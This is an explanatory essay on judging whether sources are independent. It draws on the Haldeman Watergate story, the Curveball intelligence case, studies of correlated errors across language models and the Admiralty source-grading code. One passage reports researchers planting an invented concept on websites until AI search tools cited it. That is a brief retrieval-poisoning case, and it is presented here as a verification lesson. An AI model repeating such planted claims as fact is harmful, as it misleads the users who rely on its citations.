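On 25 October 1972 the Washington Post reported that H. R. Haldeman, President Nixon's chief of staff, was one of five people who had controlled a secret campaign fund for political espionage and sabotage. The story attributed this to grand jury testimony by Hugh Sloan, the former treasurer of Nixon's campaign.

The reporters, Bob Woodward and Carl Bernstein, checked every new fact with at least two sources, according to TIME's *Woodstein Meets Deep Throat*. For this story they thought they had four. According to *All the President's Men* (Woodward and Bernstein, 1974), the editor, Ben Bradlee, met them the evening before publication and demanded to know exactly what they had asked each source and what each had replied. They had spoken to an FBI agent, to Sloan on his doorstep, and to "Deep Throat", a secret informant who was in fact Mark Felt, a senior FBI official.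 Bradlee approved the story, but the managing editor said he would feel more comfortable with a fourth source.

With the deadline minutes away, Bernstein phoned a lawyer at the Justice Department, who refused to say anything. Bernstein told him that three sources had already confirmed the story and that the reporters knew what Sloan had told the grand jury. He then said he would count to ten, and that the lawyer should hang up before the count ended if there was any reason to hold the story. The lawyer stayed on the line, and Bernstein told his editors that they had a fourth confirmation.

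The next day Sloan's lawyer said that his client had never named Haldeman to the grand jury. Haldeman (1972), in the *H. R. Haldeman Diaries Collection*, called the story "the major stir for today" and recorded that the president's press secretary had counterattacked strongly. That evening Sloan told Bernstein that he hadn't named Haldeman in his testimony because nobody had asked. The reporters later learned that the Justice Department lawyer had got the instructions backwards and had been trying to warn them off.

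The story combined two claims, that Haldeman controlled the fund and that Sloan had told the grand jury so. The claim about the fund had good support. Sloan's lawyer would not recommend an apology to Haldeman, and Deep Throat told Woodward that the essential facts were right. In the Kunhardt Film Foundation's *Bob Woodward Interview* (2017), Woodward recalled that the reporters learned months later that Haldeman had a fund of $350,000. But they had never asked Sloan exactly what the prosecutors had asked him or how he had answered. Their questions to the FBI agent had been perfunctory, and with Deep Throat they had relied on a code instead of a plain statement. Woodward called the episode "a failure of method" in the interview.

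Under Bayes' rule, a response is evidence for a claim only if the source would be less likely to give it if the claim were false. A lawyer who was confused, frightened or slow would have stayed on the line whether or not the claim was true. Bernstein had also told him what the other sources had said, which made his answer less independent even if he had understood the instructions. If Bernstein had asked the lawyer to say in his own words what he knew, the lawyer would probably have refused again, but the reporters would not have mistaken that for a confirmation.

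### Curveball

"Curveball" was the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer who claimed that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile plants. German intelligence controlled access to him and passed his information to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*. The presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb investigated the case and described it in *Case Study: Iraq* (2005), a chapter of its report on American intelligence.

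The DIA circulated almost 100 reports from one man, Curveball, between January 2000 and September 2001. The commission warned that "a daily drumbeat of reports on the same topic" looks like confirmation even when every report has the same source.

In October 2002 the American agencies' joint estimate stated with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons, and cited multiple sources for the mobile plants. Apart from Curveball, analysts had three sources, each with one report. An asylum seeker had described transportable plants in June 2001, but took the statement back in October 2003. A source associated with the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group, had described mobile laboratories. The DIA warned in May 2002 that he was a fabricator but didn't recall his report, and analysts were using it again by July. The third source had described fermentation units on trucks and railway cars.

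On 5 February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that three other sources had corroborated an "eyewitness account" of the plants. Leading to War's *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?* reproduces the passage. Nobody had told Powell that the DIA considered one of the three a fabricator.

Some CIA officers had seen the problem. At a heated meeting on 19 December 2002, an official from the division that dealt with the German service argued that the supposed corroboration showed only that Curveball had been to the site, not that he knew of any weapons work there, and that he could have taken some of his information from published material. A weapons analyst answered that Curveball's reports were detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source. The analyst's view prevailed, and a memorandum written the next day listed reasons to believe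 Curveball, including that buildings he described existed and that American contractors had reproduced his design and found that it worked.

A chemical engineer who knew the site and invented the rest could have passed both of those tests. If evidence is as likely to come from a fabricator as from an honest witness, no amount of it changes the odds that the source is honest. The analysts also discounted evidence against Curveball's account. Satellite images showed a wall across the path that he said the trailers used, but analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary structure to deceive them. They could have used the same explanation to dismiss almost any photograph that contradicted him.

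The commission did not find that the other three sources had copied Curveball, so their reports were not circular reporting in the strict sense. Something closer to it happened after the invasion, when troops found two trailers and a CIA assessment in May 2003 presented them as probable weapons plants. Curveball looked at photographs and identified components like the ones he had described, so his account and the identification of the trailers now supported each other. The Iraq Survey Group, which led the search for Iraq's weapons, concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen. Curveball had also influenced the estimate on chemical weapons. One CIA analyst told the commission that much of the confidence about those weapons had been "built on the BW [biological weapons] confidence".

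Ordinary checks exposed him. His former supervisors said he had lost his job in 1995, the year he claimed the secret programme began there. He also claimed to have been present at an accident that killed 12 workers in 1998, but travel records showed he was abroad then. The CIA finally questioned him in March 2004 and recalled his reports that May.

### Testing whether sources are independent

Each part of the intelligence system had assumed that somebody else was checking Curveball. The DIA's collectors saw themselves as a "conduit" and left validation to the analysts, while a CIA division chief assumed that other sources supported the case. The remedy is to trace each source separately, starting with where its information came from. People should describe what they saw, heard or read, and when, before hearing what anyone else has said. On a web page, a byline, a news agency credit, a link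 or a phrase such as "according to the clerk" can show where the information came from.

The next step is to compare dates and wording. Two reporters at the same press conference will have the same quotations, so matching quotations are weak evidence of copying. Matching sentences between the quotations are better evidence, and shared errors are better still. Editors of ancient texts use shared mistakes to work out which manuscripts descend from the same copy. If one writer in 100 would misspell a clerk's name in a particular way, two independent writers would both do so about once in 10,000 times. If one copied the name from the other, both would have the misspelling about once in 100 times. Shared correct statements are weaker evidence of copying, since two writers can get the same thing right independently.

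The checker then looks for the earliest version. Searching for a distinctive phrase in quotation marks will often find it. A page's displayed date may be the date of its last update, so an archived copy is a safer guide to when the page first appeared. The citations should lead back to somebody who saw the event, counted the ballots or made the decision, which they can't do if two pages cite only each other.

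Suppose an assistant says that Alder County rejected 212 postal ballots in 2024, and cites four pages, all invented:

| Page | How it knows | Clue | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| City newspaper, 12 November 2024 | Credits a news agency | Misspells the clerk's name | The clerk's statement |
| Radio station, 13 November 2024 | Gives no source | Has the same misspelling | Probably the agency's story |
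| Voter guide without an author, March 2026 | Gives no source | Has the same misspelling | Probably the agency's story |
| Party observer's blog, 13 November 2024 | The observer watched the count | Gives 209 ballots, spells the name correctly | The observer's own tally |

The four pages rely on only two original sources. The observer's number differs from the clerk's 212, so the observer probably didn't copy the clerk. Together, the two sources give good support for a figure of about 210, but the user needs the official record for the exact number.

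### Pages that assistants cite

The number of citations in an answer is almost no guide to how many original sources are behind it. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) found that ChatGPT cited an average of 2.0 pages per answer and Gemini 10.1, but Gemini's ten pages could all repeat one press release. Searching also selects for agreement, because an assistant looking for pages that support a false claim can often find some on a large enough web. Users should also search for pages that contradict the claim.

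News sites with different names can have the same owner. NewsGuard examined 168 answers about elections from seven chatbots and found that 48.2 percent cited at least one partisan site made to look like local news, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026). Only one answer identified such a site as partisan. NewsGuard sells reliability labels for news sites, so it has an interest in the result, but others can easily repeat the check. If three local news sites belong to the same political network, a user should count them as one source until there is evidence that they report separately.

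AI-written pages are harder to trace, because they often have no reporter to ask. Estimates of how often assistants cite them vary widely. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) used detection software and classed about 16 percent of the cited pages it could retrieve as AI-generated. The share was 14.7 percent for Gemini, 9.4 percent for Perplexity and 7.3 percent for ChatGPT. *RAG Collapse* (2026) put ChatGPT's share at 38.9 percent in January 2026 and 42.7 percent in June. Differences in the questions asked probably explain part of the gap, since the June figure in *RAG Collapse* was 45.8 percent for one type of prompt and 27.5 percent for another. Detectors also make mistakes. Avoiding a few notorious sites wouldn't help much, because the 25 most prominent domains in *Synthetic Sources?* accounted for only 2.9 percent of the AI-written pages.

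An AI-written page can be accurate if a person supplied the facts. A shopkeeper may have used a chatbot to write up his own opening hours, for example, in which case he is the source. If nobody supplied the facts, the page contains only what a model retained from its training or a rewording of other pages. Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia* describes tests by the Guardian in which ChatGPT's GPT-5.2 model cited Grokipedia, the AI-generated encyclopedia from Elon Musk's xAI, on the Iranian government's links to a telecommunications company and on the British historian Richard Evans. A user who sees such a citation should look for the document behind the encyclopedia entry, and give the entry no weight if there isn't one.

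Such loops can form quickly. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reports that researchers invented a concept and posted about it on sites that AI search tools cite. Four tools were citing it within a week, though most of the other topics the researchers planted failed to spread. A newly invented term may spread more easily because no other page contradicts it. When a term is unfamiliar, it is worth checking when it first appeared before counting the pages that use it.

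### When one document outweighs many reports

Some origins are more reliable than others, which a simple count ignores. Suppose the clerk's 2026 notice is 50 times as likely to give 5 p.m. if the deadline is 5 p.m. as if it is 8 p.m. Twenty websites give 8 p.m., but all copied one radio station, whose report favors 8 p.m. by a factor of 4. Starting from even odds, the odds of 8 p.m. are 4 to 50, a probability of about 7 percent. It would take three independent sources of the station's quality, with a combined factor of 64, to outweigh the notice.

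Lawyers and historians have long preferred originals for this reason. John Locke wrote in 1690 that testimony grows weaker the further it gets from the original, and noted that English courts would accept an attested copy of a record but not a copy of a copy. The Haldeman story supports this preference, because Sloan knew what he had told the grand jury, and asking him one precise question would have been more useful than the FBI agent, Deep Throat and the Justice Department lawyer together.

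Curveball is a difficult case because he too claimed to be a direct witness. A person's claim to have been present needs evidence from somewhere else, such as the travel records that eventually disproved Curveball's. Documents need checking as well. The commission also criticised the agencies for failing to authenticate documents in the nuclear case, where forged papers about uranium from Niger had misled them.

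A source can also be strong on one matter and weak on another. The clerk's notice nearly settles the deadline because the clerk administers it, but the clerk is a weaker source on how many ballots the office mishandled, having an interest in that number looking low. Similarly, a company's website is a good source for its prices but a poor one for the quality of its products. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, 64 percent of ChatGPT's citations went to providers' own websites, so a user needs to check which kind of claim the page supports.

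Even a decisive document leaves the reader relying on other people. David Hume argued that we trust witnesses because experience has shown us that they are usually right. C. A. J. Coady objected in *Testimony* (1992) that we have each personally checked only a tiny fraction of what we believe, and that most of our supposed experience of witnesses' reliability came from other witnesses. A voter who reads the clerk's notice is still trusting the clerk. That is reasonable for the deadline, and another website would add little. But the party observer's tally of rejected ballots is better evidence than another copy of the clerk's figure, because the observer had no reason to make the clerk's office look good.

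## Whether a second model counts as a second source

The easiest way to get a second opinion on an assistant's answer is to ask another assistant. iPhone Life's *How to Master Simple AI Fact-Checking Techniques* recommends rephrasing the question to see whether the answer changes, then asking other tools such as Gemini, Copilot or Claude. If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong. Agreement is harder to interpret, and people usually stop checking once they find it.

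Two models may not be independent sources, even if they come from rival companies. They can agree on a falsehood without either having copied the other. Their developers trained them on much of the same public text, so both may have picked up the same outdated rule or popular misconception. If both search the web, they may also retrieve the same page.

### How often two models accept the same false claim

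False agreement happens when two models both accept the same false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for its rate:

FA = p1 × p2 + r × √(p1(1 − p1)) × √(p2(1 − p2))

FA is the share of false claims that both models accept, and p1 and p2 are the shares that each model accepts. The correlation between their errors, r, is 0 if the errors are independent and positive if the models tend to make the same mistakes. The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation.

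Suppose one model accepts 10 percent of false claims and another accepts 5 percent. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5 percent, of false claims. Correlated errors raise that rate by the correlation times the standard deviations of the two models' errors, which are √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3 and √(0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 0.218. A correlation of 0.3 therefore adds 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.218, or roughly 2 percentage points, for a total of about 2.5 percent. The rate can't exceed 5 percent, because the better model accepts only that many. It reaches 5 percent at a correlation of about 0.69, when the weaker model accepts every false claim that the better one does.

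| Error correlation | False claims out of 1,000 that both accept | False claims that only the better model accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 45 |
| 0.3 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.69 | 50 | 0 |

The last column shows how many of the better model's mistakes a user could catch by noticing that the two models disagree. With a correlation of 0.3, that number falls from 45 to 25, although neither model is less accurate.

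Gorbett and colleagues measured these quantities on 15 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, from five families and ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. They asked each model whether fixed claims from five datasets were true and recorded the probability it assigned to "Yes". Many models leaned towards "Yes" regardless of the claim, which raised false agreement to as much as 30.2 percent. After the researchers corrected for this bias, the average pair still accepted 13.3 percent of the false claims together. Independent errors would account for 9.3 percentage points of this, and correlated errors added the other 4.0.

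Most of the false agreement in those answers therefore came from the models being wrong often, so more accurate models should agree on fewer false answers. The researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning and gave them nothing to look up, so current assistants with search should do better. But the test was easier in one respect, because the claims came from datasets. When one model checks claims that another has generated, their errors may be more correlated.

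On three of the datasets, the typical share of false claims among those that two models accepted was between 8 and 37 percent, but the researchers had paired every false claim with a true one. Most assistants' answers contain a much smaller share of false claims, so the figure for them should be lower.

### Asking the same model again

A model's second answer comes from the same parameters as its first, so it is much like a copied source. Asking the same question many times and taking the most common answer can still remove errors that occur in only a few runs, but not errors the model makes nearly every time.

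Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 members of a graduate computing course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. They put each question to a model 50 times. Some questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and others from a mathematics contest. About three-quarters of the time, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer to a science question in at least 80 percent of runs. That answer was wrong in 48 percent of those cases.

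GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models answer many more of these questions correctly. Ding also tested Anthropic's Claude models on 48 science questions, running each question ten times. When Claude Opus 4.7 was at least 80 percent consistent, it was wrong 36 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6. These figures are imprecise because there were so few questions, and Ding notes that a few of the science questions look ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct.

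More consistent answers were more often right in every combination of model, prompt and question set that Ding examined, but the relationship was weak. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports something similar for models that grade other models' answers. Seven open-weight models each graded 250 items several times, and a model's repeated grades of the same item were strongly correlated in every setting, so ten grades from one model provide much less information than ten independent grades would.

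Rephrasing a question is more useful than repeating it. When Ding reordered the answer options on 48 science questions, GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer had the same content under every order for only 35 percent of them. Some of its apparent certainty had been a bias toward a position on the list. A voter who has asked "Is the ballot deadline 8 p.m.?" could start a new conversation and ask "When does the clerk stop accepting postal ballots?", which doesn't suggest an answer. If the time changes, the first answer was unstable. If it doesn't, the voter still has only one source, and its answer may be different tomorrow, as Full Fact found.

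### Errors that models share

Switching to another company's model is a better test, but how much better depends on how different its mistakes are. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM (71 models and 14,042 questions) and one run by Hugging Face (349 models and 12,032 questions). For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions both got wrong.

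When two models both got a Helm question wrong, a user comparing their answers would have seen them agree 60 percent of the time. Random choices among the wrong options would have produced 33 percent agreement. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, agreement when both were wrong was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choices.

Models from the same company made the same errors more often, as did models with the same underlying design. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Newer, better models will make fewer mistakes, but we shouldn't expect the remaining mistakes to differ more from model to model.

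Gorbett and colleagues tested whether pairing models from different families helps. They used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect from a model's internal activity whether the model treats a claim as true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35 and false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, so the specific pair of models mattered far more than whether they came from different families.

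The formula shows why the benefit is so small. In the example above, a partner with a 5 percent error rate and a correlation of 0.3 gave about 2.5 percent false agreement. A more independent but less accurate partner, with a 15 percent error rate and a correlation of 0.1, gives 2.6 percent. A user choosing a second assistant should therefore give accuracy priority over whether it comes from a different company.

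Forecasting produces the highest correlations in this literature. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "Yes" on 568 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. Spiro defined a model's error as its probability minus the outcome, counting "Yes" as 1 and "No" as 0. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training barely changed this figure.

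Spiro calls the three models "a single oracle with noise", but the 0.77 correlation between their errors doesn't support so strong a claim. If two forecasters independently give a surprising event a 10 percent chance and it happens, both have an error of −0.9. Some of the correlation therefore reflects how unpredictable the events were. Spiro's comparison figure for human forecasters, 0.1 to 0.3, comes from other research and not from these 568 questions. All three models also overestimated the chance of "Yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a common weakness. Averaging their forecasts would not remove that bias.

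Faulty tests can also make errors look more correlated than they are. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that newer question sets inherit wrong answer keys from older ones. If a key is wrong, every model that answers correctly appears to have made the same mistake.

### Panels and majority votes

The argument for asking many models goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that a majority vote becomes more reliable as voters are added, if each is right more often than not and they vote independently. If nine such voters are each right 70 percent of the time, their majority vote will be right about 90 percent of the time.

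Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how near a real panel comes to this. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. To turn correlation into a number of votes, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average error correlation)

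The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6 votes. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated. Kohli estimated that panels of ten people doing such tasks were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, so people's errors are also correlated, but less so.

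The panel got 72.0 percent right and its best member 71.8 percent. On two other sets of questions, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Human readers also disagreed on some of these questions, so a model that differs from the majority isn't always wrong. But Kohli found the same lack of independence on items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, with the nine judges equivalent to 2.7 independent votes.

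A test with clearer answers gave the same result. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without internet access on 305 multiple-choice questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored 0.905, while a majority vote of all 15 models scored 0.843. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A few of the hardest questions were unfair, including some about a document the models hadn't received, but there were too few to explain the gap.

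Correlations between pairs of models don't fully describe a panel. For example, three models might answer four questions and each get two wrong. In one case, all three miss the first question, and each also misses one question that the other two get right. In another case, all three get the first question right, and a different pair misses each of the others. Any two models miss exactly one question together in both cases, so the pairwise correlations are identical. But only the first case has a question that all three models get wrong.

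*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that this joint failure limits how accurate a combination of models can be. If all the models get the same share of questions wrong together, no method that picks one of their answers can score above 1 minus that share. This limit applies both to voting and to software that sends each question to the most suitable model. Chen ran 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems and found 17 problems (5.2 percent) that every model missed. That was about two and a half times the number expected from the models' pairwise correlations, although 17 problems are too few for a precise estimate.

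The format of the question also mattered. On the multiple-choice version of a set of science questions, at least one model got each question right. When Chen made the models write their own answers instead, every model got the same 10 of 79 questions wrong, or 12.7 percent. With four options and dozens of models, at least one will usually guess the right letter. People normally ask assistants open questions, so multiple-choice tests probably understate how often all the available models are wrong.

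### Asking about the opposite claim

A user can catch some errors without knowing the right answer by asking about a claim and its opposite in separate conversations. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of the claims that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and if two models each accept both, they must share an error.

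The check misses what the researchers call a flip, in which a model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six, both also accept the true claim, so the check catches the error. In the other four, both reject the true claim, so the check can't distinguish their answers from those of two models that are right.

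After the correction for saying "Yes" too often, the check exposed 30 to 78 percent of false agreements in the text answers, depending on the dataset. It works best on models that contradict themselves. A model that answers consistently will pass whether it is right or wrong, so passing is weak evidence that its answers are right. The researchers proved that no check using only the models' yes-or-no answers can do better without some assumption about which claims are true.

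Exactly one of the two claims must be true. For Alder County's ballot deadline, a suitable pair is "A postal ballot that arrives at 6 p.m. on election day counts" and "A postal ballot that arrives at 6 p.m. on election day does not count". "The clerk accepts ballots until 8 p.m." and "The clerk accepts ballots until 5 p.m." are unsuitable because the real deadline could be 7 p.m., which would make both false. An assistant that agrees with both claims in the first pair has no reliable information about the deadline, and the voter can go straight to the clerk's notice.

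### Disagreement as an alarm

Kohli's results show that users should treat agreement and disagreement between models differently. The nine models were unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9 percent of them. Where at least one dissented, the majority was right only 63.1 percent of the time. Disagreement flagged 251 of the panel's 280 wrong verdicts, along with 430 correct ones. The other 29 wrong verdicts were unanimous, whereas independent judges would have made almost no unanimous errors.

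Comparing an answer with one other model's reveals disagreement less often than comparing it with eight. With the probes in Gorbett and colleagues' study, disagreement exposed only about 40 percent of the more accurate model's errors. That is still useful for a check that takes a minute of typing. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) tested a related method on general knowledge, trivia and arithmetic, measuring how improbable one model's answer was according to another model. This predicted errors better than the first model's own uncertainty did.

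In a case described in *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), developers who were testing many models on the same application tried a second model on a translation task only to save money. The two models disagreed on one item, which turned out to be the first wrong translation that the system had accepted without warning. The paper calls agreement "weak evidence of correctness" and disagreement strong evidence that something deserves a look. It adds that two different outputs can both be acceptable, so the next step after a disagreement is to check whether either output is wrong.

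When assistants disagree, the user has a reason to check their sources, and going with the majority answer skips that check. If two assistants give 8 p.m. for the ballot deadline and a third gives 5 p.m., the third may be the only one that found this year's notice. The voter should ask each assistant which document its time comes from and open those documents.

### When several models do help

The best argument for consulting several models is that users seldom know which one is best for a given question. The vote on Colombian law did worse than four models but better than the other 11, so someone who picked a model at random would probably have done better with the vote. A panel can even beat its best member. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product labels for online shops, 21 combinations of model and prompt together outperformed every individual judge, although they were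 equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. Adding new models helped more than adding new prompts, because the error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families.

Majority voting also works better when the models are about equally accurate. Chen formed all 455 trios from 15 models, and on the harder questions a majority vote scored on average 10 points below the trio's best member, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. When Chen compared only models of similar accuracy, three different models beat three answers from the best model by 2.7 points on average. On mathematics problems, the gain was 2.0 points and wasn't statistically significant.

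Asking several models is also a good way to collect candidate answers. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the Colombian law questions. A vote among the models couldn't reliably identify the right answer, but a lawyer with the statute open often could, and would have only a few answers to compare.

Adding evidence improves checking far more than adding models does. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) had three small models judge claims first from memory and then with a trusted reference text. From memory, the three models unanimously accepted 15.9 percent of the false claims made by changing a number in a true one, about three times the rate expected if their errors were independent. With the reference, they never unanimously accepted such a claim. This was an easy test, because the reference directly contradicted the altered number.

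Zhou and Lin then tested models on 190 false scientific claims, with and without the abstracts of published papers. Answering from memory, the three models unanimously accepted ten of the claims, and a panel of larger models accepted 21. When the same panels could read the abstracts, the small panel unanimously accepted none, and the number accepted by a majority of the larger panel fell from 44 to two.

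Poor evidence can lead a panel to turn down true claims. Zhou and Lin also had the small panel recheck the claims it had accepted from memory against the results of a crude search. The share of false claims it accepted fell from 21 to about 2 percent, but the share of true claims it accepted fell too, from roughly 60 to 30 percent, which is too low for the panel to be much use in confirming claims.

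A second assistant is most valuable when it finds a document that the first one didn't. Suppose one assistant cites the local radio station for Alder County's 8 p.m. deadline. A second assistant adds nothing by citing a copy of the station's report, but if it cites the clerk's 2026 notice, the notice is the second source, and the voter can read it without trusting either assistant. The voter should ask the second assistant the same question without mentioning the first answer. Bernstein made the mistake of telling the Justice Department lawyer what his other sources had said.

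Tools can also supply evidence. Two models that give the same total for a column of figures may have made the same mistake, but a spreadsheet adds the figures by a different process. Running a piece of software is a better way to check a claim about what it does than asking another model to read the code. The user still has to check that the spreadsheet contains the right figures and that the test covers the case in question.

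Mathematics offers the strongest check. A model can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program then tests every step against fixed rules. This works even if all models share the same errors, because the program doesn't rely on any model's judgement. Somebody must still confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original claim, since a correct proof of a slightly different statement would also pass. The method can't be used to check facts such as the date of a ballot deadline.

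## How intelligence services grade a source and a report separately

Checking often leaves a claim well supported but unproved, and the checker then has to tell others how far to rely on it. Intelligence services have this problem every day because the officer who meets an informant is seldom the analyst who writes the assessment. The officer knows whether the informant has lied before, while the analyst knows what satellites, intercepted messages and other informants have shown but may never learn the informant's name.

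During the Second World War, the British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed a shorthand for passing on such judgements. A letter from A to F grades the source and a number from 1 to 6 grades the information, so a report might be marked B2 or D4. Ewen Montagu, an officer in the division, credited the shorthand to John Godfrey, the division's director. It became known as the Admiralty Code, and later, after NATO adopted it, as the NATO System. NATO's 2016 intelligence doctrine still contains it.

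### The two scales

The letter stands for source reliability, which is how far a source can be trusted, judged mainly from its record. The number stands for information credibility, which is how likely a particular report is to be true, given everything else known. Older American documents call information credibility "accuracy".

| Letter | Source reliability | Number | Information credibility |
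|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable: no doubts, and a record of complete reliability | 1 | Confirmed: independent sources confirm it, and it fits what else is known |
| B | Usually reliable: minor doubts, and mostly valid information in the past | 2 | Probably true: unconfirmed, but it fits what else is known |
| C | Fairly reliable: some doubts, but valid information in the past | 3 | Possibly true: unconfirmed, but it fits some of what else is known |
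| D | Not usually reliable: serious doubts, but valid information in the past | 4 | Doubtful: unconfirmed but possible, with no other information on the subject |
| E | Unreliable: not trustworthy or competent, and a record of invalid information | 5 | Improbable: other information contradicts it |
| F | Cannot be judged: no basis for a rating | 6 | Cannot be judged: no basis for a rating |

A rating of F for a source or 6 for a report means that the rater has no basis for a judgment. These ratings come last on their scales, but the worst ones are E and 5. Every new source starts at F, as a newly released language model would, and may turn out to be excellent. A 6 is for information so unfamiliar that the rater has nothing to compare it with. An F6 report could be worthless or very important, whereas an E5 report comes from a source with a bad record and conflicts with other information.

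The two ratings "must be considered independently of each other", according to the NATO standard quoted in *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (Icard, 2024). A rater should therefore be willing to give a report from an unreliable source a high credibility rating. If a known liar reports that a bridge has collapsed, and two patrols have separately seen the wreckage, the report is rated E1. If a trusted informant insists that the bridge is still standing, that report is rated A5.

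### One report from receipt to reader

In an invented example, a clerk in a foreign port tells an intelligence officer on 3 May that a ship will unload fuel for an armoured brigade on 9 May. The officer asks how the clerk knows, and the clerk describes a booking for the northern dock with the brigade's name on it. The service could check 20 of the clerk's earlier reports, and 17 were right. Because the record is mostly good and the officer has only minor doubts, the officer gives the clerk the letter B.

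To choose the number, the officer sets aside the clerk's track record and looks at the other evidence. The harbour pilots' roster lists a large ship arriving on 9 May, and a satellite image shows fuel lorries gathering near the dock. Both fit the report, but neither shows who the fuel is for, so the officer gives it a 2 and sends it out as B2. If the ship's engineer had separately described the cargo and its destination, the grade would have been B1. If the brigade had just left the region, it might have been B5.

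The analyst at headquarters has never heard of the clerk and has to judge from "B2" how likely the report is to be true. The code doesn't give probabilities, so the analyst has to assign them to "usually" and "probably". The analyst also has to assume that the officer followed the rule. If the officer chose 2 only because the clerk is usually right, the 2 adds no information to the B, and an analyst who treats it as separate evidence will count the clerk's reliability twice.

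The number can also go out of date. It depends on what else was known on 3 May, so an analyst who reads the report a week later should check whether anything has since confirmed or contradicted it.

### How officers assign the ratings

Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968) studied the code in an American army field exercise. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, writes that fewer than half of the reports carried both ratings. When officers did give both, the letter and the number held the same position on their scales (A1, B2, C3, D4, E5 or F6) in 87 percent of the pairs, and 74 percent of all pairs were B2.

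This evidence that officers ignored the independence rule is weaker than it looks. Good sources send more true reports than bad ones do, so even a rater who judges source and report separately will produce many matching pairs of ratings. The exercise may also have included few difficult cases. Ringel, Baker and colleagues (1969), in *Human Factors Research in Command Information Processing Systems*, noted that the scenarios for such exercises rarely included ambiguous or deliberately deceptive messages.

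Icard gives the raw counts, which are more revealing. Of 695 pairs, 608 had matching ratings, and 518 of those were B2. Without the B2s, only 90 of the remaining 177 pairs match, or 51 percent. When the ratings differed, the source usually had the better one (75 pairs, against 12 for the information). Officers never rated information from a D or E source as even possibly true. So no E1 reports appeared, in which a bad source is right for once, although such reports are one of the main reasons for having two scales.

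In a follow-up study by Baker and Mace, officers on an intelligence course disagreed with the school's rating of the source about 15 percent of the time and with its rating of the information 49 percent of the time. The school's ratings were also opinions, so these figures measure disagreement, not error. Still, the information was harder to rate than the source. An officer can look up a source's record, but rating the information means recalling and weighing everything else known about the subject.

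To help officers, the army's researchers turned the procedure into a flow chart of yes-or-no questions. They made two versions, one based on the field manual and one that included suggestions from teachers at the American intelligence school in Oberammergau, Germany. Ringel and colleagues reported that neither version made officers faster or more accurate. They concluded that officers in the field didn't have time for the double rating, even with the steps laid out.

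### What the ratings mean to readers

The analyst's part of the process also has problems. Samet gave a series of paper tests twice, two weeks apart, to 37 US Army captains who were about to finish a career course in military intelligence. Another 12 captains completed both sessions, but Samet excluded them because some of their answers were incoherent.

In one test, the captains imagined a report that the enemy would attack their camp the next day, and estimated the probability of an attack under each combination of ratings. The test excluded F and 6 because nobody could assign them a probability. The table shows the average estimates in percent.

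| Information credibility | Source A | Source B | Source C | Source D | Source E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 92 | 87 | 81 | 75 |
| 2 | 86 | 81 | 74 | 64 | 56 |
| 3 | 74 | 67 | 60 | 48 | 40 |
| 4 | 55 | 48 | 42 | 32 | 24 |
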